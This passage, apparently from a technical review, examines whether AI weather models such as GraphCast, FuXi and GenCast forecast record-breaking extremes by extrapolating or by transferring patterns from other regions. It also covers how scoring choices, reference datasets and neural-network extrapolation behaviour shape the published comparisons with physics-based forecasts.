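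The largest values lay close to Dubai, but smaller ones extended from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They followed the pattern of GraphCast's internal mesh, whose links pass information between distant points. This range is wider than physics would suggest for one six-hour step. Sun and colleagues cite estimates that in six hours sound travels some 6,500 kilometres, at about 300 metres per second, and the fastest jet-stream winds travel about 2,150 kilometres. The eastern Pacific is much further from Dubai than either distance.

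From this, they argue that GraphCast's training to predict rain around Dubai could have included stronger storms in other regions. They suggest that very large receptive fields may be worth having because they allow translocation, but warn that such fields can also lead a network to learn spurious connections.

The argument confuses two kinds of influence. A receptive field shows which places affect a forecast on the day, not which past storms shaped the network's parameters. Suppose a very simple model predicts rain in Dubai as

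P = 2a + 0.01b

where a is the moisture over Dubai and b is the wind over the Atlantic. The derivatives are 2 and 0.01, so the receptive field reaches the Atlantic. But the value 2 could have come from storms over Arabia, storms over Florida or both. The derivative would be the same in each case.

A network also learns little about Dubai's rain from having a distant storm in its receptive field. On a training day with a violent storm over Florida, the correct output for Dubai is whatever fell in Dubai that day, usually nothing, so this example teaches the network at most how Florida's weather relates to Dubai's. The network learns how much rain such a storm brings from the correct output for Florida, and it can use this in Dubai if it applies the same parameters in both places. A network that does so could translocate perfectly with a receptive field only a few hundred kilometres wide, and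 a network with a global receptive field could still have a separate rule for every region. GraphCast's wide receptive field is therefore compatible with translocation but is hardly evidence for it.

### The fine-tuning experiment

The second version of the study adds an experiment in which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the published GraphCast model, continuing its training on data from 2008 to 2017. They altered the rainfall in the dynamically similar storms that their search had found. Outside a 5° by 5° box around Dubai, they capped the rain in these storms at 15 millimetres per six hours, so no 12-hour total could exceed 30 millimetres.

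The researchers trained the model on the altered data in five passes. The learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each adjustment, was only one millionth. To save memory, they trained on forecasts of up to one day, whereas GraphCast's developers had used up to three days.

The cap was just below Dubai's earlier maximum of 33 millimetres, so midlatitude storms in other regions no longer gave the network examples of heavier rain than Dubai had already experienced. The cap should have made GraphCast's good forecast worse if it depended on those stronger storms elsewhere, but should have made little difference if it depended on weaker local storms.

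The cap strongly affected GraphCast's rain forecasts between 20° and 50°N, the band that contains Dubai, but had little effect in the tropics, where other processes cause the heaviest rain. Sun and colleagues count the experiment, along with the receptive fields, as support for translocation.

The tropical result makes it less likely that fine-tuning on fewer years and shorter forecasts itself damaged the model's handling of heavy rain, because such damage would probably have appeared in the tropics too. For the shorter forecasts, Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work in which global scores barely changed. That is less reassuring, because removing every strong tropical cyclone from FourCastNet's training data did not change its scores on ordinary weather either.

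The change across the whole band is a poor test of transfer, because the researchers had altered storms throughout the band and the network learned from those altered storms. The box around Dubai is a better test because rain there kept its true values, so any weakening inside the box would have to come mainly from storms elsewhere.

Even a weaker forecast for Dubai would leave some doubt, however, because capping the rain left the storms in the training data. Their strong winds and high humidity were now paired with too little rain, which trained the network to underpredict rain in those conditions rather than just removing its examples of heavy rain.

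In the toy example with regions A and B, rain rises by 3 units for each unit of inflow above 10. Suppose a network learns this slope from storms in region B with inflows of up to 15, which bring at most 25 units of rain, and then correctly extrapolates to 55 units at an inflow of 25. It did not need B's stronger storms to do this. If someone then fine-tunes it on data in which no storm in B brings more than 20 units, its forecast for region A will probably fall as well. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the original forecast had depended on B's strongest storms.

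A drop in Dubai would show that GraphCast shares what it learns between regions, which translocation requires, but not that the model needed strong storms to get Dubai right. Testing that would require leaving the heavy rain out of the training score altogether, preferably in a model trained from scratch. Fine-tuning could also understate how much GraphCast's Dubai forecast depended on data from other regions, because the published model had already learned from the uncapped storms and five passes at a very small learning rate may not have erased all of that learning.

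### Storms within the known range

Sun and colleagues tested for extrapolation less directly, using the five midlatitude cyclones with the heaviest rain in ERA5 from 2020 to 2023. Each brought about 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours, which was within the range of the training data, where the wettest comparable storm brought 126 millimetres. But GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres. For a storm over Florida in December 2023, for example, it forecast less than 60 millimetres when 90 fell.

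They conclude that extrapolation is not a viable explanation for the Dubai forecast, because GraphCast forecasts poorly even rare storms of a strength it has seen before. The result is evidence against the model having learned a general rule for heavy rain that it could apply at any strength. It is also consistent with translocation. GraphCast's forecast of 55 millimetres for Dubai is near the top of the range it produced for these five storms, as if it had treated Dubai's storm as another strong midlatitude storm.

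However, none of the five storms required extrapolation, so the test cannot show that GraphCast is unable to extrapolate. Something else may have weakened all of its heavy-rain forecasts, including any it made by extrapolating. Sun and colleagues partly concede this, writing that neither of their studies rules out some extrapolation and that the smoothing of small-scale features could have hidden it in this study.

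The choice of storms also exaggerates the error. Suppose a model forecasts 60 millimetres for each of 100 storms. Sixty of them bring 60 millimetres, 20 bring 30 and 20 bring 90. The forecasts are right on average, but someone who looks only at the wettest storms will find every forecast 30 millimetres too low. Messori and colleagues warn about this problem, known as the "forecaster's dilemma", in which tests on events selected for their outcome favour models that forecast too much. The Dubai case has the same problem, because a single storm chosen after it happened cannot show how often GraphCast forecasts record rain that does not fall.

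Selection is not the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues also compared all daily forecasts for April 2024 with ERA5, without selecting particular storms. GraphCast forecast very heavy rain too rarely, and its shortfall was larger in the tropics than in the middle latitudes. FuXi's shortfall was much larger than GraphCast's, and both shortfalls grew with lead time.

### Why heavy rain comes out too weak

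The usual explanation for such errors is data imbalance. Training reduces the average error over all examples, most of which have little or no rain. A network can lower this average by improving slightly on thousands of ordinary days while remaining poor on a few extreme ones. Even if the network is trained to fit the extreme days, there are too few for it to learn a reliable rule. Learning theorists call this a generalisation error, which arises because the training examples are a limited sample of what can happen. A gray swan is the limiting case, because the training data contain no examples of it.

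Spectral bias has a different origin. Any rainfall map can be described as a sum of waves, with long waves giving the broad pattern and short ones the sharp local peaks. Neural networks tend to learn the long waves first and best. Theorists class this bias as an optimisation error because a network could represent the short waves, but training does not find the parameters needed. Without the short waves, a map looks blurred and its peaks are too low. The effect is greater for rain than for wind or pressure because so much of rain's pattern is small in scale.

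The way researchers score forecasts adds to the blurring through an effect called the double penalty. Suppose a storm will drop 60 millimetres on one of two neighbouring boxes and leave the other dry, and the starting state gives no clue which. A forecast of 60 for one box and zero for the other is perfect half of the time. The other half, it is penalised twice, because it is wrong by 60 in each box. Its squared errors then total 7,200, which makes the average over the two cases 3,600. A forecast of 30 for both boxes always has squared errors of 900 + 900 = 1,800. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore learn to forecast 30 for both, which is half of what one of them will get.

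More storms in the training data would not change this, because 30 would still be the best forecast under that score. A network could estimate exactly how much rain a storm will bring and still forecast half that amount because it can't predict where the rain will fall. The location is less certain in longer-range forecasts, so the score favors more blurring.

Sun and colleagues treat the double penalty as one of the causes of spectral bias. Both produce blurred forecasts, but in the example the network blurs because its training task rewards blurring, and it has found the best solution to that task. This difference affects what we can learn about extrapolation from Dubai, because a network that blurs for this reason may still represent the storm correctly, while one that never learned to represent sharp peaks may not.

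### FuXi one day and five days ahead

FuXi's two forecasts for Dubai help to separate the effect of scarce training examples from the effect of blurring. The model predicted about 25 millimetres five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead, the latter a third more than the old maximum. On its own, the five-day forecast could easily be mistaken for a failure to go beyond the local data. But both forecasts came from the first of FuXi's three sequential networks, which was trained for days 0 to 5. They relied on the same training data, so the scarcity of heavy storms in it cannot by itself explain the difference.

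Sun and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall at five days to smoothing. They split the forecast rain maps for April 2024 into waves of different lengths and compared the strength of each with ERA5. Both models' short waves were already too weak after one day. GraphCast's were only slightly weaker at five and ten days, but FuXi's weakened much further, and by day ten even its long waves were too weak. The researchers suspect FuXi's design and training, particularly its developers' efforts to reduce squared error over forecasts of up to 15 days. GraphCast's developers trained it on forecasts of up to three days. Small features become unpredictable at longer ranges, so a network trained to minimise squared error can lower that error by suppressing them.

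This is a good explanation, but the two forecasts also had different starting conditions. When the one-day forecast started, much of the unusual moisture was already on its way to Dubai, and FuXi only had to predict the resulting rain. In the five-day forecast, it also had to produce the unprecedented moisture flow. The five-day forecast's low value could therefore come partly from difficulty in producing conditions new to the region, as well as from blurring and the normal growth of errors. Comparing the moisture flow in the two forecasts would help separate these causes. If FuXi had the right amount of moisture at five days but spread it too widely, blurring would be the more likely cause.

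The one-day forecast shows that FuXi could exceed the old local maximum, but not whether it did so by extrapolating or by drawing on storms elsewhere, which had brought much more than 44 millimetres. The forecast was still 16 millimetres below ERA5, at a lead time when blurring should be mild.

Forecasts of a July 2021 storm over the Chinese province of Henan suggest that AI models can underestimate extreme rain even at short lead times. The storm broke the national record for rain in one hour. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast predicted the rain's location better than the European centre's physics-based model did, and in forecasts started a few days ahead it also predicted the rain's development better. But GraphCast underestimated the total even in forecasts that began as the rain set in, and the physics-based model's total was more accurate.

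## Do AI forecasts fail when weather records are broken?

Several groups have tested AI models on thousands of broken weather records, because one storm like Dubai's cannot show how often the models get unprecedented weather right. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that three AI models did worse on records than the European centre's physics-based model, and concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) replied in October that AI ensembles mostly beat the physics-based ensemble on records of heat and cold, with mixed results for wind. The two groups tested different kinds of model, but they also disagree about how to score forecasts of rare events and which dataset to treat as the truth.

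### The records of 2020

Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in every ERA5 land grid cell outside Antarctica. They counted any value in 2020 beyond these limits as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are not independent, because a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

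Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European centre's single high-resolution forecast. All three AI models are deterministic, so they give one forecast instead of a range. Over all days in 2020, they generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The study found the same pattern in 2018, and across seasons and climate zones.

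The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the intensity of those that occurred. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather exceeded the old record. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew much less than the AI models' for heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme local value in their training data. They attribute this to the models' design, arguing that a neural network essentially interpolates between past weather patterns, whereas physical equations have no such bound. They expect similar problems in AI ensembles because these are trained on the same ERA5 data.

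### Why good forecasts fall short on selected days

Part of this pattern would appear even if the AI forecasts were as good as possible, because of the forecaster's dilemma that also affected the Dubai study. Suppose the information available three days ahead leaves a bell-shaped range of possible temperatures, with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the forecast must be a single number scored by squared error, the best choice is 38 °C. Over many such days, this forecast is right on average. But if a researcher keeps only the days that turned out hotter than some threshold, the same forecast is too low on average.

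| Days kept | Share of days | Average outcome | Shortfall of the 38 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0 °C |
| Above 40 °C | 15.9% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.1% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The forecast is the same in every row. The shortfall grows because a higher threshold discards more of the days on which 38 °C was too high or about right. It grows almost linearly, like the errors that Zhang and colleagues found. A model with a hard ceiling at 38 °C would produce the same table, so we can't use the growth of the error with the margin to distinguish a ceiling from an ideal forecast of the mean.

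Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for any ideal mean forecast with the available information held fixed, the average shortfall on the selected days cannot shrink as the threshold rises. Real tests pool many different weather situations, so the shortfall in their results could sometimes shrink.

The same effect can make bad forecasts score well. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to compare an ideal forecast with an "extremist" one that added 2.5 units to every prediction. The extremist forecast's mean squared error was about ten times the ideal forecast's over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

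### What selection does not explain

The selection effect explains why the AI models' errors grow, but not why HRES's errors are smaller. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing these AI models with HRES is unfair because selecting records favours HRES. A network trained on squared error estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them, so its forecasts do not shrink towards the mean.

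This is only partly convincing. A single simulation can reach 42 °C where the mean forecast stays at 38 °C. But if it were a random draw from the same range of outcomes, it would still average 38 °C on the days above 40 °C, because the draw is independent of the weather that follows. It would fall short by the same 3.1 °C on average, and its scatter would raise its root-mean-square error from about 3.2 to 3.8 °C. HRES must therefore have had some further advantage on the records. It may have had better information about the coming extremes, forecast extremes too readily, or benefited from the data used to score it.

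Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for the selection problem. They plotted curves that account for false alarms as well as missed records, and HRES did better than the AI models. They also selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome, keeping only those in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. The second check avoids the selection effect, but it excludes every record that either model failed to predict, and those misses are a large part of the complaint against AI models.

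The operational GraphCast also complicates their explanation. Its developers had fine-tuned it on the European centre's analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, 2020, yet it still underestimated that year's records and did worse on them than HRES. A network may learn little from one pass through a rare event, but a lack of precedents cannot be the model's only problem.

Blurring, which tends to increase with lead time, is the most likely explanation. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and counted the records that each model forecast. GraphCast predicted 3,888 heat records two days ahead but only 1,966 ten days ahead. A fixed ceiling on its predicted values would not by itself cause that drop. At ten days, FuXi predicted 38 wind records, while HRES predicted 4,681 and ERA5 contained 2,676. Blurring explains Pangu-Weather's results less well,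 because its counts do not fall steadily with lead time.

A forecast that is too mild may still be informative. If a model's forecasts of 38 °C have often been followed by 41 °C, a forecaster can learn to treat 38 °C as a warning. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured how informative forecasts were by converting each deterministic forecast into probabilities, based on what had followed similar forecasts at the same place. By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES on the 2020 data for monthly records of every variable they tested, at every lead time. FuXi usually did almost as well as GraphCast.

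That result measures potential skill, because the conversion was fitted to the same year it was scored on. In real use, the conversion can assign probability only to values that occurred in its fitting data. If those data also define the record, it gives any new record a probability of zero. GraphCast's output may therefore rank dangerous days correctly even though the conversion to probabilities has its own extrapolation problem.

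Biegert and colleagues also describe a parallel study, with Zhang as a co-author, that comes close to a shared conclusion about the deterministic models. It compares HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the records of 2022, using the same starting data and reference for all four. HRES performs best when the models are scored only on the days when records fell. When the forecasts are converted to probabilities, HRES is best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models mostly err by missing records and HRES by raising false alarms. The researchers attribute the changes in ranking mainly to poor calibration, meaning forecast values that are systematically too low or too high, and less to an inability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones.

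### Scoring every day

Scoring forecast probabilities lets evaluators focus on extremes without selecting only the cases where extremes occurred. A score is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probabilities. The simplest example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

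In the example above, the true probability of exceeding 40 °C is about 16%. Suppose the temperature exceeds 40 °C on 16 of 100 such days. An honest forecaster who always states 16% scores 0.84² = 0.71 on each hot day and 0.16² = 0.03 on each of the others, which averages 0.13. An alarmist who always states 50% scores 0.25 every day. Lower scores are better, so the alarmist does far better on the 16 hot days but worse over all 100. The average has to include the days without a record because exaggerated forecasts score worse only on those days.

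The Brier score covers whether a record falls but not by how much. For that, researchers use a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score:

S = ∫ [F(z) − I(x ≤ z)]² dz, for z from u to infinity

In this formula, u is the old record, x is the observed temperature, F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be no higher than z, and I is 1 if x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every level above the record. If the observed temperature stays below the record, I is 1 throughout, and any forecast probability above the record adds to the penalty. If the record is broken, the penalty depends on the forecast probability of temperatures as high as the one observed.

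The score stays proper because u comes from historical data and not from the outcome, so a model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. It can still score well mainly by avoiding false alarms, which matters for the results.

### AI ensembles on the records of 2022

Van Velthoven and colleagues applied these scores to four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, GenCast-mini (a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (the operational form of Google DeepMind's FGN). They compared these with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. The test covered land outside Antarctica in 2022, on a 1.5-degree grid, at lead times from two to ten days. Monthly records came from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021.

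To evaluate forecasts beyond the record, they raised the threshold in steps matched to the local climate. If a place's July record is 40 °C, and its hottest July temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, two steps beyond the record is 43 °C. The table gives the improvement in the threshold-weighted score over the physics-based ensemble for forecasts made two days ahead. A minus sign means the AI model did worse.

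| | Cases beyond the record | Improvement at the record | Cases two standard deviations beyond | Improvement there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5,129 | 18% to 34% | 28 | 55% to 62% |
| Cold | 1,665 | 34% to 41% | 203 | 20% to 42% |
| Wind | 2,971 | 16% to 19%; GenCast-mini −29% | 200 | Positive; GenCast-mini −37% |

The AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble shrank with lead time. At ten days, it was 2% to 10% for heat at the record level and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the ensemble at ten days, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

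The growing advantage for heat is weak evidence against a ceiling, because such extreme heat occurred in 28 of some 4.8 million combinations of place and time, and several of those cases may belong to the same heatwave. The score at that threshold comes almost entirely from days without such heat.

Van Velthoven and colleagues divided the improvement between days with a record and days without one. With the threshold at the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain for heat came from days without a record, when it gave a record a lower probability than the physics-based ensemble did. For the other three models, the share was 54% to 58%. With the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini had higher penalties than the physics-based ensemble on the 28 cases that occurred. They still scored better overall because the physics-based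 ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5.

Fewer false alarms are a real improvement, since people stop acting on warnings that keep proving wrong. But a model with a hard limit on its forecasts would also avoid false alarms beyond that limit, so this part of the gain isn't evidence that AI ensembles can extrapolate. The cold records are better evidence. Two standard deviations beyond the record, all four AI models had lower penalties than the physics-based ensemble on the cases that occurred, and WeatherNext 2's penalty was about half as large. These 203 cases may also come from only a few cold spells, and selecting them by outcome brings back the forecaster's dilemma. Even so, the models must have given substantial probability to cold well outside the local record, which a hard local limit would have prevented.

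### Which dataset counts as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so these tests check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather, such as ERA5 or the operational analysis. The operational analysis is the state from which the European centre starts each HRES forecast. It comes from a newer version of the centre's physics-based model than ERA5 does, and has finer resolution. The two datasets often contain different records. In the repeat of the 2020 test, ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records and the operational analysis 4,102, but only 2,548 appeared in both.

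Van Velthoven and colleagues kept the forecasts and the selected records fixed, and changed only the dataset used to measure the errors. The table shows the root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for records broken in ERA5 in 2020.

| | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against operational analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against operational analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
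| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For record heat, HRES performs worst of the four models when forecasts are compared with ERA5 and best when they are compared with the operational analysis. The same reversal occurs for record cold. For record wind, HRES performs best in both comparisons.

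In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored each model against its own reference, ERA5 for the AI models and the operational analysis for HRES. The table therefore compares GraphCast's error of 1.42 °C against ERA5 with HRES's error of 0.87 °C against the operational analysis. This method avoids penalizing models for systematic differences between the datasets, but a cell that breaks a record in ERA5 may do so partly because of an error in ERA5, which the operational analysis need not share. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the heat records selected in ERA5 were slightly milder in the operational analysis, so HRES had a somewhat easier target. When Van Velthoven and colleagues selected the heat records in the operational analysis as well, HRES's error rose from 0.87 to 1.16 °C.

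Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the operational analysis as the common reference, and HRES still performed better. The mixed references therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the operational analysis is produced with the same model as HRES. The wind finding looks firmer than the temperature finding because it holds for every combination of references in the later study, at least for errors on records that occurred.

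The choice of reference data also affects how the AI ensembles score. When scored against the operational analysis, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the level of the heat record, and most did better only for more extreme heat. WeatherNext 2 had an advantage because it was fine-tuned on that analysis. The old records and the local scales still came from ERA5, whose climate differs from that of the current physics-based model. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may explain part of the AI models' growing lead in extreme heat.

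Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast on heat in 2022. They examined forecasts up to five days ahead, on a much finer grid than Van Velthoven and colleagues used. Measured against the operational analysis, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too cool in forecasts started 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

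A standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble closed most of that gap, leaving it missing only 9% to 16% of records. Its earlier misses therefore came largely from systematic errors that forecasting centres routinely correct. The AI models still led on the proper scores. Against ERA5, the results were again mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

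At 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles forecast records better than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, while GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. Both still missed about half of the station records completely, compared with 62% to 63% for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. The stations are not fully independent, since both reconstructions use their measurements, but the AI models did not train on them directly. The station results are probably the best evidence that the AI ensembles' advantage on heat records is real and does not come from the choice of reconstruction.

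### Cyclones and heat two weeks ahead

Tropical cyclone forecasts show a similar split between location and intensity. Chalumeau and colleagues evaluated forecasts of 178 storms, starting each 15-day forecast about 12 hours before the first recorded wind observation. They scored each model by how densely its ensemble members clustered around the storm's true position. GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble on 68% of the 106 storms from 2021 to 2023 with enough data, and FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%. For 2025, operational GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble on 78% of the storms scored.

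The AI models also had a larger advantage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, which suggests that their skill is not limited to ordinary weather. But the peak winds in FGN and GenCast were still too weak after fine-tuning on the operational analysis, where storms are stronger than in ERA5. Their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5, their initial training data. Some of the weakness may therefore come from reproducing the weak storms in that data rather than from a failure to extrapolate.

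This test has a selection problem too, because it includes only storms that reached hurricane strength. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that judging the probability of a cyclone would also require periods without one. The test would not penalize a model for turning every tropical disturbance into a hurricane.

Deterministic AI models predict extremes less well at longer lead times. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models on six extreme heat episodes, including the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, at lead times of 10 to 15 days. They counted a temperature as extreme if it was at least two standard deviations above normal for the place, date and time of day. FuXi had the smallest average temperature error over land worldwide, 8% below that of a forecast of normal conditions, but at most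 lead times it predicted fewer than 10% of the heat extremes because its maps had become too smooth.

The AI model that predicted the largest share of the extremes was the European centre's AIFS, with 17.7% at ten days ahead and 11.2% at 15 days. The centre's physics-based model predicted more than any of the AI models. It also forecast 15% to 20% fewer heat extremes than occurred, so over-forecasting cannot explain its lead. The American physics-based model predicted even more of the extremes, 37% at ten days, but it forecast about 40% too much extreme heat. After the score was adjusted for chance hits, the gap between AIFS and the European physics-based model was much smaller.

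These heat extremes were rare but not necessarily records, so the training data often included comparable temperatures, even from the same place. The models' poor results are therefore better evidence of blurring than of a failure to extrapolate. They also suggest that the good results of AI ensembles may not apply to single AI forecasts, which are still widely used.

### Local records and distant precedents

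A model may correctly forecast a local record through translocation rather than extrapolation. For example, the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but such heat was already ordinary in summer in southern Spain and Iraq. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

For many of the records, the training data may include a precedent at the same location. Most of these tests define records separately for each calendar month, so a temperature that breaks the April record may be common there in June, though perhaps with a different weather pattern. Biegert and colleagues also tested records for the whole year, which rules out precedents at the same location but not in other places, and the AI models still did well after their forecasts were converted to probabilities.

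Failures are also hard to interpret. An AI model that underestimates a British heat record may have failed to extrapolate, but Spain has had hotter days, so the model may instead have failed to transfer what it learned there. It is also possible that heat arises in different ways in the two countries, or that the forecast is blurred.

The withholding experiments with cyclones removed strong storms everywhere, so the models could not learn from strong storms in other regions. Without retraining, researchers could sort the existing records by whether ERA5 contains an equally extreme and dynamically similar event elsewhere, but none of these studies does so. If AI models did well on records with distant precedents and badly on those without, translocation would be the better explanation for their success. Judged by temperature alone, very few records would lack a precedent, because a value hotter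 than anything in the global training data can occur only in the hottest places on Earth.

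## Why might a network transfer a pattern but fail to continue a trend?

Many weather networks apply the same parameters at every location, so they can use what they learn from a storm over Florida to forecast a similar storm over Dubai. But they have no example to learn from when a storm is stronger than any in the global data. The forecast then depends on how the network behaves outside its training data. Networks often continue in a straight line or drift back towards average values, and the real atmosphere may do neither.

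### What the data leave open

Suppose a model learns from examples of y = x² with x between −1 and 1, then has to predict y at x = 2. The answer is 4 if the same formula holds there. But a function that equals x² up to x = 1 and then stays at 1, or climbs to 1,000, fits every example equally well. More examples from the same range would not show which function is right. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, therefore call extrapolation impossible without an assumption that links the unseen range to the seen one.

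Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) measure how far a class of functions falls short of this by how much two of its functions can differ at a distance δ outside the data if they agree everywhere inside it. For straight lines, the difference is zero. For functions whose slope stays between −L and L, it can reach 2Lδ. For functions required only to increase, it has no limit, so knowing that more moisture always brings more rain does not limit how much rain a record inflow could bring.

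Every model that gives an answer at x = 2 therefore relies on some assumption, whether or not its developer chose it.

| Model | Behaviour beyond the data | Answer at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based model | Repeats the value at the edge | About 1 |
| ReLU network that keeps its edge slope | Follows a straight line | About 3 |
| Network that reverts to its average output | Settles on a constant | About 0.33 |
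| Second-degree polynomial | Follows a parabola | 4 |

A tree-based model sorts inputs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether x exceeds 0.9, and predicts the average output of the training examples that gave the same answers. With no higher cutoff, an x of 2 gets the same prediction as an x of 0.95. A random forest averages many such trees, so it cannot predict a value above the highest output in its training data either. *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes* (Watson, 2022) warns that random forests may be a poor choice where predictions above that maximum matter.

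Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit adds a bend to the network's output, which is straight between bends and past the last one. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so a network that keeps this slope predicts 1 + 2 = 3 at x = 2 instead of 4.

### Straight lines

A ReLU network's output has finitely many bends, so it must eventually become straight. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this tends to happen almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained networks on various nonlinear functions and followed the predictions outwards along lines from the origin. Straight lines fitted these predictions with an R² always above 0.99.

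They also proved a version of this result for two-layer networks trained on squared error. The proof assumes the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and is trained in infinitely small steps. Real networks satisfy neither condition, but the same behaviour appeared in the experiments across different depths, widths and learning rates.

Extrapolating along a straight line helps little if the slope is wrong. The networks extrapolated poorly when the true function was a quadratic, a cosine or a square root. Even when it was linear, they needed training data in every direction around the origin to extrapolate correctly. In an example by Shen and Meinshausen, a network fitted a cubic curve almost perfectly inside the training range and behaved arbitrarily outside it. This is compatible with straight-line extrapolation, because networks that agree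 inside the training range can follow different lines outside it. The answer of 3 in the table is therefore what a well-behaved network would give, and another training run might give a different answer.

Developers can change the assumption by changing the design. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratics well. A four-layer version did not, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree. A simpler remedy is to give the network x² as its input, so that the relation to learn is a straight line and continuing it gives 4. Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why graph neural networks succeed at some tasks, such as finding shortest paths in larger networks than any in training. The developers had built the nonlinear steps into the architecture or the inputs, which left only near-linear relations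 to learn. This requires someone to know the right nonlinear step beforehand.

### Drifting back to the average

Networks with many inputs often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images and texts became less like the training examples, the networks' outputs drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if used for every input. Under squared error, that is the average training output, which for x² with evenly spread examples is one third.

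Researchers found that a network's predictions tend to drift toward an average output as inputs become less like its training data. They saw this on eight datasets, with three ways of scoring errors and with both convolutional networks and transformers. In one test, they rotated handwritten digits further and further, and the predicted probabilities approached the overall frequencies of the digits. They argue that a trained network's weights respond to features common in its training data. An unfamiliar input matches these features less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. What remains comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds, which together produce something close to the average output. Their proofs cover only simplified ReLU networks. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool a network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

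Whether a network follows a line or drifts to a constant may depend on how the input differs from the training data. Xu and colleagues made inputs larger along a fixed direction, while Kang and colleagues used inputs increasingly unlike the training examples. A record storm could differ in either way, as a stronger version of a familiar pattern or as a combination absent from the training data.

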